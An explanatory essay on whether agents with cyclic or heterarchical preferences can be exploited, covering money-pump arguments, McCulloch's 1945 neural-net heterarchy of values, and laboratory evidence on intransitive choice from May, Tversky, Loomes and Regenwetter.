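# Can an AI agent hold cyclic or heterarchical preferences without being exploitable?

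## What are cyclic and heterarchical preferences, and what counts as exploitation?

An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most decision theorists regard such preferences as irrational. Their best-known reason is that a trader could charge the agent a small fee for each swap around the cycle, leaving it with the item it started with and less money. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch did not see cyclic preferences as a defect. In 1945 he described a small network of model neurons that chooses in a circle, and he called the result a heterarchy of values, in contrast to a hierarchy of values, in which every goal is ranked on a single scale.

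### The vocabulary of preference

A preference, in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the word, is a comparative evaluation that belongs to some agent. It differs from a claim that X is objectively better than Y, and also from a judgement about X alone. Formal treatments usually start from one relation, written X ≽ Y and read "X is at least as preferred as Y", and build the others from it:

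- Strict preference (X ≻ Y): X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- Indifference (X ∼ Y): X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold.
- Preferential gap (X ∥ Y): neither holds.

Preferences are complete if they have no gaps, meaning that for any two options X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds. They are transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z. They are acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity, so an agent's preferences can be acyclic without being transitive.

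Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle, as an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows. The book defends the view that rational preferences must obey rules like transitivity. In the example, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers the sweeter cup. If the drinker cares only about taste, one lump ties with two and two ties with three, yet three beats one. This violates transitivity, but there is only one strict preference, so there is no cycle. Now suppose the drinker also wants to cut down on sugar, and takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. Then one lump beats two, two beats three, and three still beats one, which is a preference cycle.

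A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. No such function fits a cycle:

To represent the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, a utility function u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). The first two inequalities give u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third.

A single utility function cannot represent a gap either, since of any two numbers one is larger or they are equal.

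### The dean and the three contracts

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) is the source of the standard example of a cycle that costs money. Mr. S. can have one of three university posts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B because the prestige outweighs a $500 difference in salary, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the prestige.

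Davidson and colleagues allowed that each of these comparisons might rest on a good reason. Their first objection, which doesn't depend on trade, was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally. They proposed that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, but whichever post Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. They then introduced a cynical department head who offers to move Mr. S. from post to post for a fee, an idea they credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

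Gustafsson retells the story with a dean who charges $20 a time. The professor starts with contract A.

| Swap | Why the professor accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) for C (assistant) | $1,000 more salary outweighs the lost rank | $20 |
| C (assistant) for B (associate) | Higher rank for only $500 less | $40 |
| B (associate) for A (full) | Higher rank for only $500 less | $60 |

The professor now holds the first contract again and is $60 poorer. The dean has given up nothing and can offer contract C once more.

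The name "money pump" dates from 1965, and the 1955 version of the argument is rougher than the one that became standard. In the 1955 version, the department head collects $25 twice and is proposing a third swap when the story ends. Gustafsson thinks it is unclear whether Davidson and colleagues meant to show a man paying for what he could have kept for free, or only that he would regret any choice he made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general idea to Frank Ramsey, who observed in the 1920s that a clever bettor could arrange a sure loss for anyone whose degrees of belief and preferences broke certain rules.

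A money pump works on an agent with cyclic preferences only if the agent will keep paying to swap. The Stanford Encyclopedia's analysis requires that the options can be combined with a second good, such as money, and that the agent would pay some amount for the next swap however much it has already spent. An agent that cared more about each dollar as the fees mounted might stop after a few rounds. Gustafsson treats willingness to pay as a requirement of rationality. Someone who strictly prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, so there should be a slightly worse version of A, written A−, such that A ≻ A− ≻ B. If so, a cyclic agent can't escape the pump by preferring never to pay for anything. This reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that cares only about things that come in whole units, because even the smallest possible payment may be too much. For that case Gustafsson replaces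 the certain payment with a small chance of paying, and the exploiter still risks nothing.

The pump also requires an agent that treats each offer as if it were the only one, which decision theorists call myopic choice. A professor who foresaw all three swaps could refuse one of them, and the later literature is largely about whether some other series of offers would still exploit him.

### What counts as exploitation

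Here, an agent is exploited when it ends up with a dominated outcome even though it knew the offers in advance and the exploiter knew no more than it did. An outcome is dominated if another available outcome is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A full professorship minus $60 is dominated by the same professorship without the $60 loss. An assistant professorship minus $20 is not dominated, because it pays more than the full professorship the professor gave up for it. Losing money in a trade is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploitation. An agent that doesn't care about money is no worse off for handing it over, and an agent can be exploited through any other good it does care about.

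Under the conditions on knowledge, losses caused by ignorance or mistakes do not count as exploitation. A collector might buy a forged stamp from a dealer who knows it is forged, or a buyer might misread a price tag, but neither loss shows anything wrong with the structure of the person's preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires that the exploiter not rely on any knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks. He also reports a different suggestion from the philosopher Briggs, that the test should be whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expected.

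An agent is exploited only if its preferences stay fixed while the offers are made. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each might reflect a consistent ranking that he holds only at that moment. A man who prefers one post on Monday and another on Tuesday may pay a fee to switch because he has changed his mind.

Gustafsson states the rule by comparing two plans open to the agent at the outset. In the first, the agent walks away from every offer and keeps X. In the second, it ends up with X−, which is worse than X in some respect and otherwise the same. An agent that knows which decision problem it faces, and prefers X to X−, should not follow the second plan. The rule is narrower than a general demand to get the best result on offer, because it only compares a plan's result with walking away. An agent that keeps X but misses a bargain does not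 break the rule, since it has given up nothing it had.

By this standard the dean's story is incomplete. The professor seems to learn of each offer only when the dean makes it, so a defender could attribute the loss to surprise. If the dean had described all three swaps beforehand and the professor had still taken them one by one, the result would count as exploitation. But his refusal to think ahead would then be partly to blame, and showing that the cycle alone was at fault would require a different money pump.

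An agent is exploitable if some possible series of offers would produce the loss, whether or not anybody ever makes them. For Gustafsson, the likelihood of such offers doesn't matter, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on its luck in the situations it meets. That is a reasonable position about rationality, but it leaves open how much a cyclic agent would actually lose, which depends on who it deals with and how often.

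### Cycles, gaps and plural objectives

In McCulloch's narrow sense, a heterarchy of values is a preference cycle, like the coffee drinker's. Arbib, in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, points out that the word's dictionary meaning was "the rule of an alien", and that writers on cybernetics came to use it for structures that look hierarchical but are not. Today, someone who says that an agent's values are not hierarchical may mean that the agent has cyclic preferences, preferential gaps, or only several goals. How far a trader could exploit the agent depends on which of these is true.

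A person choosing between an apple and an orange may have a preferential gap, which can be tested by slightly improving one option. If the person were indifferent, taping a small coin to the apple would make them prefer it, but if they have a gap, they may still prefer neither. In the usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* follows, two alternatives are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The other Stanford entry gives a harder example, the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Some apparent gaps disappear once the person has thought the choice through, but others remain.

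Gaps in people's preferences are easy to miss because the usual ways of asking about preferences don't let people report them. When developers collect comparisons to align AI systems with human values, they generally make people pick one of two alternatives, without the option of saying that the two are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the practice for this reason, and adds that forced answers can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

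The gap exposes the agent to a kind of loss. Someone holding the apple has no preference against swapping it for the orange, and then none against swapping the orange for a slightly bruised apple. After both swaps, the person has a worse apple than at the start. But the person can refuse the second swap, in which case the trader has only exchanged one fruit for another. Gustafsson calls such a scheme non-forcing and thinks it would be a poor way for a trader to earn money. He also argues that a longer series of offers can force the loss, but only under further assumptions about how a cautious agent chooses.

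Plural objectives are the most familiar case, and the label by itself settles very little. Suppose a tenant compares three flats by rent, size and distance from work:

| | Rent | Size | Distance from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
| Middle | Flat 2 | Flat 3 | Flat 1 |
| Worst | Flat 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |

If the tenant gives three points for best, two for middle and one for worst, and counts rent double, the flats score 9, 8 and 7, an ordinary ranking that a utility function can represent. If the tenant prefers whichever flat wins on at least two of the three criteria, Flat 1 beats Flat 2, Flat 2 beats Flat 3, and Flat 3 beats Flat 1. Gustafsson mentions this majority rule among the known sources of cycles. A tenant who calls one flat better only when it wins on every criterion has a gap between each pair. The objectives are the same in all three cases, so whether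 the tenant can be exploited, and how, depends on the rule for combining them. Mr. S. also had two reasonable objectives, rank and pay, and his trouble came from letting pay count only when the difference was large.

The same issue matters for predicting how capable AI systems will behave. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, summarizes the argument that they will tend to maximize something. An agent with intransitive preferences pays for trades that take it round a cycle, so competition may over time favour agents that behave as if they maximized one objective, even if nobody designed them that way. Reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, adds to this pressure by scoring actions with a numerical reward. If the argument holds, giving a system cyclic or plural values would do little to stop it from pursuing one goal at the expense of everything else, since the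 pressure to avoid losses would gradually remove those values. People usually cite a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern here, which shows that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, behaves as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function. But *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that exploitation appears nowhere in that theorem. Whether an agent must satisfy the four conditions to avoid exploitation is a separate question, and money pumps are the main attempt to answer it.

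## How did McCulloch argue that values can run in a circle?

McCulloch's argument about preference cycles is based on the study of nerves and doesn't involve trade. In 1943, he and the mathematician Walter Pitts published a model of the neuron as a unit that either fires or stays silent, which Powers (2020), in *The Cybernetic Origins of Life*, names as McCulloch's most famous work. In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), McCulloch asked how neurons would have to connect for an animal's preferences to run in a circle. The five-page paper cites only the 1943 model.

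### Purposes as closed circuits

McCulloch's argument begins with reflexes in the original sense of the word, in which a disturbance starts at an organ, travels into the nervous system and returns along a nerve to the same organ. He called this kind of closed loop a drome, and held that every purposive activity is one. The loop may run partly outside the body, as when thirst sends an animal to water and drinking ends the thirst. In *Machines That Think and Want*, he compared such loops to the governor of a steam engine, in which two balls on a spinning shaft fly outward as the engine speeds up, and so throttle it. The loop's goal is the set speed to which the engine returns. A body has many such loops, each holding a different quantity steady, such as a temperature or a pressure. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch and Pitts inferred that the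 goals of different loops may have no common measure.

Two circuits can drive incompatible actions. An animal that swallowed and inhaled at the same moment would die, so McCulloch and Pitts reasoned that one circuit must be able to inhibit the other. The 1945 paper bases its account of choice on this kind of conflict. An observer sees a choice when one of two incompatible acts happens and the other doesn't. McCulloch wrote that this requires two complete circuits and an inhibitory link from one to the other. Preferring A to B then means that A's circuit inhibits B's when both are active.

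He drew a hierarchy as nested loops, each dominating all the loops inside it. He said this drawing fits on a flat page without crossing lines. One goal dominates all the others, one gives way to all the others, and the preferences in between are transitive. He equated this order with the claim that values are "magnitudes of some one kind", like lengths or weights. He also traced the word "hierarchy" to the priestly ranks of the church and compared a higher rank's authority over a lower one to inhibition.

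### The crossing and the torus

If C's circuit inhibits A's, the order closes into a circle. McCulloch found that the flat drawing then needs one crossing, which he called a diallel. The three inhibitory links now form a ring that runs across all three purposes and isn't the path of any one of them. The simplest surface on which the net can be drawn without a crossing is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The three loops can circle the tube at different places, and the inhibitory links run the long way round, from A to B to C and back to A, without crossing any loop.

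He concluded that six neurons, two for each circuit, are enough for an animal with no highest good. No theory that places values on a single scale could predict such an animal's choices.

McCulloch's conclusion about six neurons is sound, but it depends less on topology than he suggested. His later paper, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, describes the same two nets more simply. In both, A inhibits B and B inhibits C. In the hierarchy A also inhibits C, while in the heterarchy C inhibits A. The nets therefore differ in the direction of a single link, which doesn't affect whether lines cross. If the three loops are placed at the corners of a triangle, neither net needs a crossing. The 1945 paper's drawing has a crossing because it nests the loops, and the paper gives no anatomical reason for nesting them.

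McCulloch also tried to estimate how complicated circular values could become. He listed the number of crossings, d, and the largest number of circles, D, for three to seven options, and offered a formula:

D = 2^(√(¼ + 2d) − ½) − 1

| Options | Crossings (d) | Circles as listed | Circles by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
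| 7 | 15 | 31 | 31 |

The 4 in the second row is probably a mistake. Among four options with a strict preference between each pair, there can be at most three circles, two with three options and one with four. But for five options the same count gives up to twelve, while the paper has seven. Either McCulloch meant something narrower than a circle of preferences or he miscounted. Nothing else in the argument depends on the figure. He wanted to show that even a brain with ten billion neurons has a finite number of circles, and his upper limit has about 42,000 digits.

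### Three options at once

Both papers describe an animal choosing between two options at a time, and Arbib likewise explains the net by what it does with each pair. Neither paper covers the case in which A, B and C are all available together, where the ring gives no stable choice.

Suppose each unit is active exactly when its inhibitor is silent. If A stays active, B is silent, so C is active, so A must be silent. If A stays silent, B is active, so C is silent, so A must be active. Each assumption contradicts itself, and no steady state exists. If all three units update together, starting with only A active, the net goes through six states and returns to the first:

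| Step | Active units |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | A and C |
| 2 | C |
| 3 | C and B |
| 4 | B |
| 5 | B and A |
| 6 | A |

Each option is replaced by the one that beats it. In the hierarchical net, A inhibits both of the others, so under the same rule the choice settles on A.

Real neurons fire at varying rates, so the on-off rule might seem too crude. *Bifurcation analysis of the dynamics of interacting subnetworks of a spiking network* treats a ring of three groups of 4,000 inhibitory neurons each, and describes their firing rates with equations that Robert May and Warren Leonard had used for three competing species:

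dx₁/dt = k·x₁(1 − x₁ − a·x₂ − b·x₃)

dx₂/dt = k·x₂(1 − b·x₁ − x₂ − a·x₃)

dx₃/dt = k·x₃(1 − a·x₁ − b·x₂ − x₃)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the firing rates, k sets the speed of change, and a and b are the strengths of inhibition in the two directions round the ring. Suppose a is above 1 and b is below 1. When group 2 fires at its full rate of 1, group 1 faces a growth rate of 1 − a, which is negative, so it dies away. When group 1 fires at its full rate, group 2 can still grow, because 1 − b is positive. Group 2 therefore beats group 1, and by the same reasoning group 3 beats group 2 and group 1 beats group 3. What happens when all three are active depends on the sum of a and b:

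| Strength of inhibition | Two groups active | Three groups active |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both below 1 | Both keep firing | All settle at the same rate |
| One above 1, one below, sum under 2 | One always wins, in a circle | All settle at the same rate |
| One above 1, one below, sum over 2 | One always wins, in a circle | The lead passes round without end |
| a and b both above 1 | The group that starts ahead wins | The group that starts ahead wins |

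The two middle rows show identical choices from every pair. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) confirms that the circle exists for any values on either side of 1, and that the sum determines whether the system is drawn towards it. So knowing every pairwise preference of such an animal would not be enough to predict what it would do with three options. It would not pick one in either case, but would start all three acts weakly if the sum were under 2 and keep switching if the sum were over 2.

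Neuroscientists call this endless switching winnerless competition, and *Mathematical frameworks for oscillatory network dynamics in neuroscience* (2015) notes that it needs at least three units. In the idealized equations the switching slows down, and *Perception and self-organized instability* describes a system that spends longer and longer near each state before moving to the next. A little noise prevents the slowdown. According to *Mutual Emotion-Cognition Dynamics* (2009), the noise must be strong enough to keep the switching at the desired rate but weak enough not to throw the system off its path.

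An animal needs this kind of rotation to produce a sequence of movements. *Model of the Songbird Nucleus HVC* (2016) applies the idea to a brain area in songbirds where neurons become active in sequence, and lists earlier applications to rhythm-producing circuits and the hunting behaviour of molluscs. But rotation is a poor way to choose between acts that exclude each other, where, by McCulloch and Pitts's reasoning, one circuit has to dominate. An animal wired in a ring would need another rule for such cases, such as acting on whichever circuit fires first and ignoring the others until the act is finished.

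The gap weakens McCulloch's remark in the ethical robots paper that he saw no reason to expect either wiring to have greater survival value. He gave no argument for this, though the two nets do use the same number of cells. But an animal that meets food, a mate and a predator together must act, and only the hierarchical net determines its response without help.

### The rectangles, the rats and the election

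The fact that a net can be built doesn't mean that any animal has one. In the 1945 paper, McCulloch said only that researchers in experimental aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had all found cases of circular preference, without naming any. He gave details later, chiefly in the ethical robots paper, which he read at a New York conference in September 1952 and published in 1956. Most of that paper is about machines that could learn the rules of chess by playing against opponents who quit after an illegal move. He discussed circular preference as an obstacle to ranking all goods from worst to best.

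One of McCulloch's cases was his own finding that people's preferences among three rectangles, divided into two, three and five equal parts, ran in a circle. In *Machines That Think and Want* he added that the rectangles were very similar, that the circle appeared both in the average and in the individual subject, and that he had thrown the data away as inconsistent. Nobody can now check how often each person gave the same answer. This matters because a person who can barely tell three things apart will sometimes produce a circle by chance.

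In the other case, McCulloch reported that a hundred male rats, deprived of food and sex for a set period, will all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. McCulloch and Pitts had earlier claimed only that "almost all" of the rats preferred food to sex. Neither paper names an experiment, and a search of the rat literature found none that reports all three results.

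Parts of the claim have parallels in other experiments. *Degree of Hunger in the Rat* (Erdahl, 1958) reviews choice tests from the 1920s onward in which rats chose food over a mate more often than the reverse. *Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) describes experiments at Columbia University in which male rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a mate. Males separated from females for a day crossed about thirteen times in twenty minutes to reach one, compared with about three times when the compartment beyond the grid was empty. But hungry rats also crossed the grid for food, so the third preference, for avoiding shock over food, could only hold with a stronger shock, one that stopped rats from seeking food but not from seeking a mate.

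The Columbia experiments could not have shown a circle, because Warden tested one drive at a time and kept the others as quiet as possible. The rats that crossed for food were not also deprived of sex. He distrusted direct choices between food and a mate, because hunger and sexual arousal affect each other and nobody knew how much starvation was equivalent to a given period without sex. The first link in McCulloch's circle also depends on how it is tested. In *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, Sachs and Marsan gave thirty males a choice between food and a receptive female after up to six days without food. Twenty-five of them ejaculated twice within half an hour, and twenty-one of those put off eating until afterwards.

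Even if every rat behaved as McCulloch said, the result would not be a preference cycle. When a rat chooses between food and a mate, neither comes with a shock. When it chooses between a mate and avoiding a shock, the mate does come with one. The rat is therefore choosing among five outcomes, and one scale fits all of its choices:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Food without a shock | 5 |
| A mate without a shock | 4 |
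| A mate with a shock | 3 |
| Neither food, mate nor shock | 2 |
| Food with a shock | 1 |

A rat with these values prefers food to a mate (5 against 4), a mate with a shock to nothing (3 against 2), and nothing to food with a shock (2 against 1). The only odd thing is that a shock takes four points off food and one point off a mate, which would make sense if pain spoiled a rat's appetite more than its interest in mating. The rats would be evidence against the idea that each drive has a fixed strength, which an experimenter can weigh against a fixed amount of pain. McCulloch also attacked that idea, calling attempts to put the drives on one scale a "gratuitous headache". But these rats could still have a utility function, because it assigns numbers to whole outcomes, such as food with a shock.

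His third example is an election. Three people sit in a circle, and each ranks himself first, the neighbour on his right second and the neighbour on his left third. When two of them run against each other, the third casts the deciding vote, so each person beats the neighbour on his right and the results form a circle, like the tenant's flats under majority rule. McCulloch used the example to explain why his model of society stopped at two members. It is the only one of his three examples that needs no data, and it suggests how parts of a single brain, each with a consistent ranking, could produce circular choices if they settled their conflicts by majority.

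### Does a circle rule out a common scale?

McCulloch concluded from the existence of circular preferences that "for values there can be no common scale", and held that one instance was enough to prove it. One real cycle does rule out a utility function for that agent's choices among those three options at that time. But it doesn't show that the agent lacks a common scale for everything else, or that other agents have cycles. Controlled experiments are needed to find out how common cycles are.

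McCulloch also claimed that a circle shows consistency "of a higher order" than a ranking does. The net is consistent in that it gives the same answer each time it meets the same pair. Davidson and colleagues required something different. They objected that Mr. S. prefers another post to whichever one he takes, which remains true however reliably he repeats his answers. "Higher order" seems to refer to the torus, a more complicated surface than the plane, but needing a more complicated surface to draw a set of preferences doesn't make them better. The historian Steve Heims, whom Powers quotes, found McCulloch's style "literary rather than scientific" and his terms imprecise, which is a fair description of this passage.

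Later neuroscience has produced evidence for the common scale that McCulloch called a superstition inherited from Plato. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, finds claims throughout the behavioural, cognitive and brain sciences that the brain represents the values of different options in one currency, or must do so in order to choose. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from monkeys choosing between different amounts of different juices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain above the eyes, fired according to how much the animal valued the juice it chose, whichever juice that was. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies of people and argued that a nearby region tracks the value of different kinds of reward, such as food and money, on one scale.

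These findings are evidence against McCulloch's claim that values have no common measure, but much weaker evidence against circular choice. A brain can measure values on a single scale and still choose in a circle if the value it gives an option depends on the alternative. Mr. S., for example, might combine rank and pay into one signal and still choose in a circle, as long as small differences in pay add nothing to that signal. To rule out cycles, researchers would have to show that an option keeps the same value whatever it is compared with.

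Walasek and Brown (2023) also reject a common currency, arguing in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people have no universal scale of value. They argue that incommensurable values pervade everyday choice, and that this limits most models of decision-making in economics and psychology. Their view is close to what McCulloch believed about goals, but it supports preferential gaps at least as well as it supports cycles, because someone who cannot compare a career with a friendship may have no preference between them and need not have cyclic preferences.

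### What became of the word

The word "heterarchy" soon lost its connection with circular preference. Arbib gives the example of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who stressed heterarchical control in problem-solving in a 1972 report from their artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. In such a program, the parts can call on one another instead of being controlled by a single part at the top.

Writers on organizations moved the word "heterarchy" further from its original meaning. von Goldammer, Paul and Newbury (2003), in *Heterarchy*, complain that an online dictionary of cybernetics defined it as an organization resembling "a network or fishnet" and didn't mention McCulloch. They prefer the reading of the philosopher Gotthard Günther, who in the 1970s took McCulloch's 1945 paper to be about logic. They argue that diagrams of networks and circles fail to capture the idea, because any path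 through a diagram visits its points in order of time, and that order is transitive. They conclude that heterarchical processes cannot occur in physics and that differential equations cannot describe them. The ordinary differential equations for the ring of three groups are a counterexample, because in them group 2 beats group 1, group 3 beats group 2 and group 1 beats group 3. Which group beats which at each moment need not be transitive just because the order of the moments is.

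Some later accounts credit McCulloch with showing that the human brain is not a hierarchy, but his paper deals with a net of six neurons and only speculates about larger ones. The looser meanings of "heterarchy" can also lead readers to assume wrongly that an artificial agent has circular preferences whenever no part of it is permanently in charge. A program with heterarchical control in Minsky and Papert's sense has no such part, yet it may still rank every outcome on a single scale. Circular choices can also arise in a program with one part firmly in charge, if that part compares options by majority rule.

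## Do people and animals have cyclic preferences?

Since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly got people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, usually with options that trade one quality against another. It is harder to show that anyone's preferences are cyclic, because a person whose ranking changes between questions can give the same answers. The best evidence for cyclic preferences comes from a minority of people choosing between specially designed gambles. When researchers have made people pay for similar inconsistencies, most soon stopped making them.

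### Circular choices in the laboratory

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory often fails to describe people's preferences even approximately. He asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
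| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No student had the reverse cycle. In each pair, the partner these students preferred ranked higher on two of the three qualities, so they may have used the same majority rule as the tenant comparing flats. But each student judged each pair only once, so we don't know whether they would have repeated their answers.

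Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for circles that people would repeat. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7 in 24 | $1.46 |
| b | $4.75 | 8 in 24 | $1.58 |
| c | $4.50 | 9 in 24 | $1.69 |
| d | $4.25 | 10 in 24 | $1.77 |
| e | $4.00 | 11 in 24 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better chance when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of doing this, and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

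Six of the eight students showed cyclic preferences. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Five students' cycles were statistically significant by Tversky's test. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with these gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, so the cycles depended on the gaps being small enough to ignore.

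Mr. S., the professor with three job offers, ignored small differences in pay in the same way. But Tversky proved that preferences can be cyclic even when people use all the information available. Suppose someone compares two options one feature at a time, turns each difference in value into a score, and picks the option with the higher total. If the options have three or more features, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if every score is proportional to the difference. For example, someone who more than doubles the score when the difference doubles will have intransitive preferences among some options.

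Most of the students told Tversky that people's preferences are transitive and ought to be. When Tversky showed one student the cycles in the student's own choices, he replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky also cited evidence from Kenneth MacCrimmon that people tend to change cyclic choices once they see the cycle. Unlike McCulloch, these people did not regard their cycles as consistency "of a higher order".

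Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, started from a theory that predicts which way round people will go. Participants each drew a sealed ticket numbered from 1 to 100 and chose between pairs of options like these:

| Option | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
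| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

According to regret theory, people compare each prize with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. One large gap also counts for more than two smaller gaps that add up to it. Suppose that getting £18 instead of £4 counts for 8, £8 instead of £0 for 6, £18 instead of £8 for 5, £4 instead of £0 for 3, and £8 instead of £4 for 1. These weights are invented, but they fit the theory, and they produce a circle:

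| Choice | Case for the first option | Case for the second option | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | £8 over £0 on 30 tickets: 30 × 6 = 180 | £18 over £8 on 30 tickets: 30 × 5 = 150 | B |
| C or B | £4 over £0 on 40 tickets: 40 × 3 = 120 | £8 over £4 on 60 tickets: 60 × 1 = 60 | C |
| A or C | £18 over £4 on 30 tickets: 30 × 8 = 240 | £4 over £0 on 70 tickets: 70 × 3 = 210 | A |

Regret theory allows this circle but rules out the reverse one. Loomes and colleagues gave 200 people five sets of options each. Ninety-eight people chose in the predicted circle at least once and never in the reverse, while 19 chose in the reverse circle at least once and never in the predicted one. Eleven chose in both circles, and 72 never chose in a circle. Loomes and colleagues argued that random mistakes would produce both circles equally often. If so, the odds against a result this lopsided are more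 than ten trillion to one.

### Noise or a cycle?

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a professor who lets a student choose two possible meeting places and then picks whichever is closer to the room where she has just taught. Her ranking of the three places is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. If each pair comes up equally often on each day, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her choices taken together look cyclic even though her ranking is transitive every day.

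Tversky's test treats the professor as intransitive because it takes whatever a person chooses more than half the time as what the person prefers. This is the same trap as McCulloch's election, with days in place of voters. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

Here P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, and the condition must hold for any three options labelled A, B and C. If a transitive ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise, at least one of the first two terms is 0, so the left side is at most 1. For someone who switches between transitive rankings, the left side is an average of these values, so it is also at most 1. A cycle in which someone always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A violates the condition, because the left side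 is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

| Person | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Left side | Do majority choices form a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws equally from ABC, BCA and CAB | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| Has a true cycle and follows it 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Has a true cycle and follows it 65% of the time | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Usually ranks A above B above C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | No |

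The last person would pass Tversky's test, but no mixture of transitive rankings could produce those choices. If A beats B in 90% of the rankings and B beats C in 90%, both are true in at least 80%, so A should beat C at least 80% of the time. The third person shows that passing the triangle inequality doesn't prove preferences are transitive. Someone with a real cycle passes if they follow each preference in it no more than two-thirds of the time.

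Many of the classic results look weaker under this test. Tversky's first student chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. But Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that, with only 20 choices per pair, a person whose rankings changed but were always transitive could depart at least this far from the condition about a third of the time. Only the third student, whose highest value was 1.35, clearly failed. An earlier reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne, which kept Tversky's condition but corrected his statistics, also found a significant violation in only one student.

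Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened. Each student made 818 choices, covering an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Unrelated gambles came in between to keep students from remembering their earlier answers. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied the inequality perfectly and only two broke it by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a test with a 5% error rate would produce about that many false alarms. But both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, so that student may well have had cyclic preferences.

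They also tested 107 sets of group data, including May's and those of Loomes and colleagues, and found four significant violations, again about what chance would produce. That doesn't by itself explain why the circles in Loomes's experiment went mostly one way, but changing rankings can also produce that pattern. If the professor drew a new ranking for every question, she would choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%, and the reverse circle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%.

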